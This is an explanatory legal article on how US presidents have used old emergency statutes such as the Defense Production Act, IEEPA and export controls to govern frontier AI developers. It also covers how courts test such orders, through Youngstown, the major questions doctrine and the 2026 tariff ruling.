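# Using old emergency statutes to govern frontier AI, and how courts limit it

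## Why old emergency laws are being applied to AI developers

Congress has never passed a statute to control frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Since 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations have wanted to make these companies report on their work, serve the military or keep foreigners away from their products. Lacking a law for this, they turned to laws that Congress had written for war production, sanctions and export control. The loose term "emergency statutes" covers laws like these, which give the executive branch unusual economic powers for war, national defense or a declared emergency.

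People disagree about how large the gap in AI law is. The blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* includes a statement from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems, and no agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that calling AI ungovernable is an overstatement because several existing laws already give officials tools over it. An important one is the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Both positions can be right, because Trahan wants rules written for AI, while the CSET paper is about powers that officials already hold, and powers created for one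 purpose may not work for another.

### What an executive order can do by itself

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to direct how agencies use the authority they already have, but the order creates no new power. An order that binds a private company therefore needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman, facing a strike during the Korean War, ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court struck the order down. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue it had to "stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. Congress had passed two laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman could not rely on them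 because the government admitted that it had not met those conditions.

The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. A president who intervenes in the economy therefore has to claim authorization from Congress or act on doubtful legal ground, according to *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 note in the *Harvard Law Review*.

Recent events show the limits of executive orders. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Alasdair Phillips-Robins said in a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2025) that it is a list of tasks for agencies and does little by itself beyond putting political pressure on Congress and the states. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that neither the Constitution nor Congress lets a president override state AI rules by order. When section 702 of the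 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed in June 2026, an administration official told The Washington Times (2026) that an executive order would have "serious limitations" and could not fully replace it.

The same limit helps explain why Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, makes developers' participation voluntary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and invites developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Developers may decline, which the research service lists as a possible gap in coverage. Biden needed a statute for the compulsory part of his 2023 order.

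### Training, weights and remote access

Which statute fits an order depends partly on how the technology works. To train a frontier model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months on a huge amount of text and other data. The software predicts the next piece of data, compares the prediction with what actually comes next, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. Later rounds of training reward useful answers. The final weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or consent.

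Some developers publish their models' weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell remote access. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the server runs the model and returns only the answer.

These differences matter legally because each old statute covers only particular things and transactions. Export controls apply when something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. A developer that ships weights to a buyer in Paris has clearly sent something abroad. If it keeps the weights in Virginia and answers a question from Paris, it has sent only text, and lawyers can argue about whether that exports the model. Sanctions law requires a foreign interest in the transaction, which a training run in a domestic data center may lack. The DPA covers "materials, services,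 and facilities", which might include chips, remote access and data centers, though those words fit a steel mill more easily than a set of files. Open-weight models raise further difficulties. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

### Declaring a national emergency

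Some of the old powers are available only after the president declares a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets a short procedure for this. The president signs a declaration, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The president must also name the statutes whose powers the administration means to use. The Act does not define an emergency, and Congress does not have to vote for one to begin.

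An emergency ends after a year unless the president gives notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. Presidents do this routinely. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses. The 1976 text originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not take legally binding action that way, and in 1985 Congress switched to the joint resolution.

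One technology emergency was already in force before the disputes of 2026. Biden declared it in August 2023 over certain countries' progress in sensitive technologies with military uses, to control American investment in those countries. Trump extended it to August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Renews Tech Threat Emergency to Foil Foreign Foes* (2025). The declaration rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that lets the president block or regulate foreign-linked transactions in a declared emergency. IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat, so a president could not use the existing one to cover a new danger from AI.

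### The candidate statutes

Five laws come up most often when lawyers ask what a president could use against an AI developer.

| Statute | Year | Original purpose | Trigger | What the executive may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA) | 1950 | Steer industry toward Korean War production | The president judges the action necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense; no declared emergency | Make companies fill government-backed orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities; demand information; finance production |
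| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | 1977 | Rein in peacetime use of a 1917 wartime trade law | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" with its source wholly or largely abroad | Investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest |
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | 2018 | Give a permanent basis to controls on civilian technology with military uses | The Commerce Department finds a national security or foreign policy need; no declared emergency | Require a license before an item, software or technology goes abroad or to a foreign national, including by letter to a single company |
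| Communications Act, section 706 | 1934 | Put communications networks at the government's disposal in war | A presidential proclamation of war or threat of war; for radio, also public peril, disaster or another national emergency | Close or take over radio stations and, in war or under threat of war, wire facilities, with compensation |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | 1948 | Secure arms deliveries for the peacetime military | The president finds that national security calls for prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program | Place a compulsory order with a plant able to make the goods, and take over the plant if the owner refuses |

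Section 18 was one of the two seizure laws that Truman chose not to use in 1952. People debating AI have so far mostly discussed it and section 706 as possibilities, while the government has relied on the DPA and export controls.

Laws described as "emergency powers" have different triggers. A president can use the DPA's main powers even when there is no emergency, provided the purpose is "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly. According to the Mercatus Center, the definition covers energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space as well as military programs. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding idea of national defense to turn a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

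Presidents' use of IEEPA has changed in a similar way, according to the *Harvard Law Review* note. Before the 2010s, they mostly used it in foreign crises that were not economic in origin. Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis, George H. W. Bush placed an embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, and George W. Bush froze the assets of terrorist groups after September 11. In 2025, Trump used the same law to impose tariffs on goods from around the world, on the theory that trade deficits and the decline of American manufacturing were themselves the emergency. A president who uses these statutes for AI is therefore continuing a practice that both parties had established before frontier models mattered.

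ECRA belongs in a list of old emergency laws because the ordinary licensing system it now authorizes ran on emergency power for more than twenty years. Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and it needs no emergency, but the previous export statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, kept expiring. When it lapsed in 1994, President Bill Clinton declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the licensing rules in force. The threat he named was, in substance, that foreigners would have unrestricted access to American goods and technology without the expired statute. Congress briefly revived the old Act in 2000, but it lapsed again in 2001. George W. Bush then declared another emergency, on which the licensing rules rested until Congress passed ECRA.

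### From the 2023 reporting order to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, using the DPA to make developers of especially large models disclose their training and safety tests, as described in Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).
- January 2024: technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attack that use of the DPA days before the order's first major deadlines, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).
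- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds the order on returning to office.
- February 2026: the Supreme Court rules in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.
- February 24, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatens to use the DPA against Anthropic, a step some experts call unprecedented in the Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.
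- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the voluntary testing order.
- June 12, 2026: the Commerce Department uses export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, a move the Brennan Center calls chaotic.
- July 1, 2026: Anthropic's withdrawn models return.
- September 14, 2026: Trump declares that the government already has the power it needs.
- October 13, 2026: the voluntary framework is still unpublished, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reports.
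- December 2026: the DPA reaches its expiry date unless Congress renews it.

### Trump's claim that existing law is enough

The September statement came two days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a framework for slowing AI development and the heads of several rival companies endorsed it. Trump replied on Truth Social: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Reuters, in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), published by Fox News on September 18, reported that Trump was relying on the DPA and existing national security laws. Experts warned in the same report that these Cold War tools had never been tested against frontier models.

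The criminal half of the claim has some substance. In June, Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize AI-assisted crimes under the federal laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. Those laws suit people who misuse a model, but they are a poor fit for a developer who has not committed fraud or hacking. Prosecutors also generally act after the harm has occurred.

As a precedent for regulating AI developers, Trump said the administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad, 'things'". He named no episodes, but *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) lists two from the same year. The first is a temporary export restriction that lasted nineteen days. *Anthropic incident leaves confusion about Trump administration's AI regulation* (Shivaram, 2026) reported at the time that people were confused about the administration's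 legal authority for it. The second is the Defense Department's attempt to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which a judge ruled illegal. These episodes are weak evidence that existing law suffices, because a company may obey an order just to avoid an expensive fight, and its obedience is little guide to how a court would rule.

Some members of Congress evidently want to give the government more explicit power over AI. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm".

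Until such a bill passes, the president's power over AI companies has to be judged order by order, looking first at what the order tells the developer to do and then at the statute the president cites for it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote in Lawfare about Hegseth's threat that the legal answer "depends on what the government is actually demanding". If the Pentagon wants Anthropic to sell it a product that other customers can already buy, and to serve it first, the demand resembles the orders the DPA has long supported. If the Pentagon wants a product that Anthropic does not offer to anyone, the government has to show that the DPA lets it dictate what a company makes. The legality of an order to shut out foreign users depends on what counts as an export, while an order to stop a training run in Texas may involve no export and no foreigner at all.

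## How a court tests an order made under an old statute

A judge who hears a company's challenge to a government order has to decide whether the government had the power to give it, whatever the judge thinks of the policy. For an order based on an old statute, that usually means four questions:

1. Has the event or finding that activates the statute occurred, and will the court look behind the government's word that it has?
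2. Do the statute's words cover this kind of act, done to this kind of thing?
3. Is the claimed power so large that the government needs clear authorization from Congress?
4. If the statute does authorize the order, does the Constitution forbid it anyway?

The company can defeat the order by winning on any one of the four questions. Judges often go straight to whichever question settles the case, and they avoid the constitutional one if they can.

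### Youngstown and Justice Jackson's categories

The steel seizure case shows why the statute matters so much. Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, a few hours before the steelworkers' strike was due to begin, and the commerce secretary made the companies' presidents operating managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The government argued in court that even a short strike would endanger the nation, so the president had "inherent power" to prevent one. Six Supreme Court justices rejected this argument on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

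The government did not use the DPA for the seizure in *Youngstown*. It told the justices that the Act's own seizure procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The case therefore offers little guidance on how far the DPA reaches. Some accounts, including *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025), mistakenly describe the seizure as a use of the DPA.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have used more than Justice Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about the subject:

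- **Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
- **The act conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act survives only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

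Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had already set out other ways to seize property, and Truman had used none of them. Black noted that in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment allowing emergency seizures in labor disputes.

A lawsuit over an AI order would largely be about which group the order belongs to. If the DPA or IEEPA covers the order, the president starts from the strongest position. If the order goes beyond the statute, the statute's limits and procedures can count against it, because they show what Congress was willing to allow.

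Jackson also refused to recognize an unwritten emergency power. He suspected that the founders had left it out because emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that Congress could pass emergency statutes in advance, and that in 1939 the attorney general had counted ninety-nine grants of emergency or wartime power. People could at least read those laws and learn their limits. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, replied that the majority's approach left the president powerless when the need was greatest. He listed presidents who had acted first and won approval later, including Lincoln, who seized rail and telegraph lines without a statute.

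### Whether the statute's trigger was met

The Defense Production Act is easier to invoke than the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Its main powers depend only on the president's judgment about national defense, while IEEPA requires a declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.

Courts rarely reject the factual side of such a finding. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* says they are especially reluctant to second-guess the executive branch on whether an emergency exists, and gives examples of how weak a security finding can be. In 2018 Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminum in the name of national security, although the Defense Department disagreed that the imports threatened its supplies. Lower courts were unwilling to push back. In January 2025 Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying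 U.S. Steel after the government's review committee had failed to reach a conclusion, reportedly overriding the national security adviser and the secretaries of state and defense.

A company would probably do better to argue that the president's finding, even if true, doesn't meet the statute's requirements. Whether a threat comes from abroad depends partly on facts and partly on what Congress meant by those words, and judges interpret words for themselves. A president who finds that a model in a Texas data center could help criminals build weapons has described a danger but not yet identified a foreign source for it.

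A court can also accept that an emergency exists and still rule against the government. Vinson pointed out in *Youngstown* that the steel companies had offered no reason to doubt Truman's finding of national peril, and they won anyway. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court majority called the public's interest in fighting COVID-19 indisputable but ended a federal freeze on evictions. *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned the HEROES Act, a 2003 law that lets the education secretary "waive or modify" student-loan rules in a national emergency. The pandemic was a declared emergency, but the Court held that the Act did not allow the secretary to cancel about $430 billion in loan principal (Faegre Drinker, 2023).

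### Whether the words cover the act

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves.

That makes it harder to stretch an old law over a new technology. Before 2024, an agency could argue that a word such as "materials" or "facilities" might reasonably include a model's weights. Now it has to persuade the judge that this is the best reading. Ward, who works on the defense industrial base at the Pentagon, points out that the same change opens the Commerce Department's rules for DPA orders to challenge. Few people have litigated the Act, so a lawsuit may be the only way to learn whether the department has read it correctly.

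*Loper Bright* still leaves officials some room. Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion, with words such as "appropriate", and the court then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. The DPA contains such language. Judges may also give weight to the executive's experience. Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor whom Ward quotes, expects the ruling's effects on foreign relations to be "more likely to be ripples than waves". Ward is less sure that a court would treat a multibillion-dollar compulsory order to a major American company as a matter of foreign relations.

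### When the claim is large enough to need clear authorization

A court can reject even a plausible reading of a statute under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), where Chief Justice John Roberts traced the idea to earlier cases in which agencies had read sweeping powers into general words. The government lost all six of the cases below.

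| Case | What the statute covered | Power the agency claimed | Why the Court rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "Drugs" and "devices" | To regulate tobacco products, and even ban them | Congress would not hand over so large a decision in such a cryptic way |
| *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) | An "air pollutant" | To require greenhouse-gas permits from millions of small sources, such as hotels and offices | The agency had never claimed such power over so much of the economy |
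| *Alabama Realtors* (2021) | Measures necessary to stop the spread of disease | To halt evictions across most of the country | The 1944 law listed measures such as fumigation, and no earlier rule under it came close in size |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Hazards at work | To make 84 million workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests | The workplace safety agency had imposed nothing like it in half a century |
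| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | The "best system of emission reduction" for power plants | To push electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar | "System" was too vague, and Congress had refused to pass a similar program |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules in an emergency | To cancel about $430 billion of loan principal | Changing existing rules does not include creating a vast new cancellation program |

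To courts, one sign that a claim needs this extra scrutiny is that the agency has rarely or never used the power before. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used the provision at issue in *West Virginia* only a handful of times since 1970, and always to make individual plants run more cleanly. Roberts quoted an older opinion in which Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that when officials who would be alert to a power never claim it, that suggests they do not have it.

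A vast effect is another sign that a question is major. The EPA's plan would have cut coal's share of electricity from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. Ward tries to draw rough dollar thresholds from the cases, with about $50 billion enough to invoke the doctrine and $500 billion "staggering", but admits that this oversimplifies. Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) argue that size alone never triggers the doctrine without evidence that an agency is trying to transform its own authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* notes that the Court has not clearly explained when a question is major or what counts as clear authorization.

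Courts are also suspicious when the decision lies outside the agency's expertise. The EPA had admitted in a budget request that predicting trends across the electricity system required skills it had not traditionally needed. Roberts wrote that nobody would expect the Department of Homeland Security to make trade policy, even if doing so reduced illegal immigration. By the same reasoning, the Commerce Department has the expertise to decide whether a model may be exported. It would have a harder time explaining why an export office should set safety standards for models that never leave the country.

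Finally, courts consider whether Congress has declined to grant the same power. The majority in *West Virginia* cited failed bills from 2009 that would have created a trading system for carbon emissions. Proposing new AI powers therefore carries a small legal risk. If the bill to let Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems fails, a developer could cite it against a president who claims the same power under the DPA. Bills fail for many reasons, though, so a failed bill is weaker evidence of what an earlier Congress meant than the text that Congress passed.

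The government can still win a case that raises a major question. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), about tax credits for health insurance, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the tax agency's reading of the statute but independently reached the same one, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia* makes the main argument for reading old statutes broadly. Congress knows that it cannot foresee every problem, she wrote, so it uses broad words to let expert agencies deal with new and large ones. On her view, the novelty of frontier AI would be a reason to read an old law generously. The majority would doubt that Congress had put such a power in an old law without saying so clearly.

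### Clear-statement rule or ordinary reading

The justices who use the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule meant to protect Congress's lawmaking power. The Congressional Research Service's *Clear Statement Rules, Textualism, and the Administrative State* (2023) describes such a rule as a presumption that courts should not give a statute a certain meaning unless Congress has plainly required it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett considers the doctrine part of reading words in context.

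In *Biden v. Nebraska*, Justice Barrett used the example of a babysitter to show how context affects the meaning of a broad instruction. A parent hands the sitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun, and the sitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip literally fits the instruction, but most people would say the sitter had gone too far. They would think differently if the parent had left park tickets on the counter.

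The disagreement could change the result of an AI case. Under Gorsuch's approach, a judge might decide that the government has the better reading of the DPA and still rule against it because the words are not clear enough. Under Barrett's approach, the size of the power claimed is one clue among several, and earlier practice or a related statute can support the government's reading. The 2026 tariff ruling did not settle the matter. Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) reports that Gorsuch and Barrett continued the argument in separate opinions, while Kagan and two others reached the same result without using the doctrine.

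### Kavanaugh's argument about national security

Justice Brett Kavanaugh would not apply the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, because he thinks it does not reflect what Congress usually intends when it legislates in those fields. He explained this in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, where he joined the majority as the Supreme Court (2025) upheld the way the Federal Communications Commission funds subsidized phone and internet service. He accepted that the doctrine applies to domestic rules. On security and foreign policy, he wrote that Congress means to give presidents wide room to protect the country and writes down limits when it wants them. He added that threats change quickly, and that presidents have some constitutional power in these fields even without a statute.

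Kavanaugh wrote only for himself, but he repeated the position in his dissent from the 2026 tariff ruling. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) concluded that his argument was the stronger one. Three justices in the majority answered that emergency statutes and foreign affairs get no exemption, and neither view has five votes.

The dispute matters for AI because a president will almost certainly describe an order to a frontier developer as a security measure. The *Harvard Law Review* note objects that administrations present such measures to the public as help for domestic industry, then defend them in court as matters of foreign affairs. It argues that the usual reasons for deference, which are expertise, speed and secrecy, lose their force when a president is reshaping the domestic economy over many years. Jackson drew a similar line for the president's military command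 in *Youngstown*. He would give it the widest latitude when the president used force against the outside world, but not when the president turned it inward on a labor dispute.

Kavanaugh's argument would therefore help the government most with an order to keep a model away from a foreign military. It would help less with an order on how an American company trains a model for American customers, though a government lawyer could reply that people anywhere might use the same model against the country.

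### Whether the Constitution forbids it anyway

An order that fits its statute can still fail, for example if a court finds that Congress gave away too much of its lawmaking power. Since 1928 the test has been whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the president, and the Court has only rarely found one missing, most famously in two cases from 1935. The FCC won under this test in 2025, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the limit is even weaker in national security. An AI developer is therefore unlikely to defeat the DPA or IEEPA with this argument.

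Objections based on the company's own rights are more promising. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use and to follow due process. The First Amendment limits orders that suppress or compel speech, which could matter for published weights and mandatory reports. These protections apply even where Congress has clearly authorized an order. Jackson noted that when a court strikes down an act Congress authorized, the ruling usually means the federal government as a whole lacks the power.

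### The eviction freeze, step by step

*Alabama Realtors* shows how a court applies these questions together. In March 2020 Congress paused evictions for 120 days at properties with federal support. The pause expired in July and Congress did not renew it. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then banned evictions from all residential property nationwide, with criminal penalties. It relied on section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorizes regulations that officials judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states.

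Nobody seriously doubted that the conditions for using the statute were met, since the pandemic was real and the statute left the need for a measure to the officials' judgment. The case was decided on the statute's wording. After its general grant of power, section 361 lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, followed by "other measures". The majority read the list as a guide to the kind of measure Congress had in mind, one that acts directly on the disease. An eviction freeze works much less directly, because it helps only if some evicted tenants would have moved to another state while infected.

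The Supreme Court then said that the scope of the power the CDC claimed would count against the government even if the text were ambiguous. The freeze covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental aid, which the majority took as a measure of the economic stakes. Officials had rarely used section 361, and then mostly for quarantines and for bans on selling animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella. The majority also asked what limits the CDC's reading would leave, since the agency might then order free grocery deliveries for the sick or free computers for people working from home.

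Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, argued in dissent that the list extended the agency's powers rather than narrowing them, and that "other measures" should be given its plain meaning. Health officials had restricted evictions during the influenza outbreak of 1920. The statute also allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. Most awkwardly for the majority, Congress had extended the CDC's freeze by a month in December 2020, in a law that mentioned section 361. Breyer took this as a sign that Congress accepted the agency's reading. The majority emphasized that Congress had not extended the freeze again.

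Because the statute did not support the freeze, the Court did not need to decide a constitutional question when it ruled on August 26, 2021. A trial judge had found the freeze unlawful on May 5 but put that judgment on hold during the appeal, so landlords remained under the CDC's rules for most of the sixteen weeks between the two rulings.

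## The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs

The eviction case concerned a public health law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court considered similar questions about IEEPA, the law a president might well cite to cut an AI developer off from foreign customers. Six of the nine justices agreed that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The case had nothing to do with technology, but seven justices wrote opinions that together give the fullest picture available of how the current Court reads emergency economic powers.

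### Two emergencies and a tariff on almost everything

Trump declared two emergencies in early 2025. The first concerned illegal drugs entering from Canada, Mexico and China, and he responded with a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 percent on most Chinese goods. The second concerned trade deficits, and he responded with a tariff of at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. Less than a week after imposing the trade-deficit tariffs, he raised the trade-deficit rate on Chinese goods from 34 percent to 84 percent. The next day he raised it to 125 percent, which brought the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145 percent.

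The ruling affected more than $130 billion that the government had already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Government lawyers pointed to projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and to trade agreements that could be worth $15 trillion.

Two small businesses, including the educational toy company Learning Resources, sued in the federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and twelve states brought *V.O.S. Selections* in the Court of International Trade, which hears disputes arising from tariff laws. Both groups won in 2025. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit then upheld the trade court's decision on the fairly narrow ground that IEEPA did not authorize tariffs of unlimited scope, amount or duration. Four of its judges would have held that IEEPA authorizes no tariffs at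 all, and another four dissented.

Importers kept paying the tariffs after winning in the lower courts because those courts put their own decisions on hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The trade court ruled in May 2025 and the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026, so the importers waited almost nine months, compared with sixteen weeks for the landlords. The justices also decided that only the trade court could hear such a challenge, and they ordered the district court to dismiss the toy company's suit, the case that gave the ruling its name.

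The government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so the tariffs' legality depended on IEEPA. Trump claimed only the first of Justice Jackson's three *Youngstown* categories.

### Why "regulate" does not include "tax"

IEEPA's main grant of power lets a president, in a declared emergency, investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit eleven kinds of dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. These include use, transfer, importation and exportation. The government relied on "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart in the statute.

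Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, started with the ordinary meaning of "regulate", which is to control something or subject it to rules. He admitted that this describes much of what a government does, but people do not usually use the word to mean taxing, and a tariff is a tax on imports. He then looked at how Congress uses the word. Many federal laws let officials regulate something, and the government could not name one in which that included a power to tax. Its lawyers conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates securities trading, cannot tax the trades. Roberts found that when Congress deals with both powers, it names both.

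The surrounding words supported the same conclusion. Each of the nine verbs gives the president a way to sanction foreigners or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and none of them raises revenue. Roberts added that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissenters believed, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink". The passage also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional.

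Roberts also relied on history. Presidents have used IEEPA regularly since 1977, but none before Trump had found a tariff power in it. Roberts called this strong evidence that the power does not exist. The Court had drawn that sort of inference in *West Virginia v. EPA* under the major questions doctrine. Here, all six justices in the majority joined this part of the opinion, including the three who reject the doctrine.

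The government's most appealing argument was that IEEPA lets a president ban an import altogether, so it would be strange if he could not take the milder step of imposing a tariff on it. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury. This is a good answer because a tariff, unlike a ban, gives the president revenue that Congress never voted for, and Congress had good reason to guard the power to tax more closely than the power to ban.

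The majority held that the power to regulate imports does not include tariffs, but did not otherwise define its scope. It also did not rule on whether drugs and trade deficits were genuine emergencies, although the government had claimed that no court could review those declarations. The case therefore gives little help to a developer who wants to challenge whether an emergency exists.

### The part that only three justices joined

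Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, in a passage that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He thought the doctrine especially strong here because taxing is one of Congress's core constitutional powers. When Congress has shared its tariff power, it has used words such as "duty" and attached limits. One law caps the rate at 50 percent, another allows 15 percent for 150 days, and others require an investigation and public hearings first. The government's reading would let a president escape all of these limits by declaring an emergency that Congress would struggle to end. Roberts added that the trillions of dollars the government said were at stake far exceeded the sums in earlier cases, even the student debt in *Biden v. Nebraska*.

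The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them to give presidents room to respond. Roberts answered that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*. He repeated Jackson's warning about emergency powers and pointed out that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the one Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago.

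Roberts accepted that Congress may well intend to give presidents wide discretion in many foreign and security matters. He refused an exception for tariffs because in peacetime the Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, and he set aside "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". This leaves room for a government lawyer defending an AI order to point to the president's own constitutional authority over military matters and foreign relations.

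### The argument over method

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result without the major questions doctrine. She counted 99 possible actions in IEEPA, which pairs nine verbs with eleven kinds of dealing. Ninety-eight of them raise no revenue, and the government argued that only the remaining one does. She also thought that reading a tariff power into IEEPA would defeat the careful limits in the tariff laws. Justice Jackson cited committee reports from 1941 and 1977 as further evidence that the wording was meant for freezing or controlling foreign-owned property.

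Gorsuch wrote 46 pages, largely to answer his colleagues. He accused the Kagan group of inconsistency because justices in it had read broad words generously in the eviction, vaccine, power plant and student loan cases but were now reading equally broad words narrowly. They relied on the size of the power, the lack of earlier use and the way Congress normally delegates, and he took this reasoning to be the major questions doctrine under another name. Kagan replied in a footnote that she had not converted to the doctrine. She wrote that her method looks at each statute's words and context, and will favor officials in some cases and not in others.

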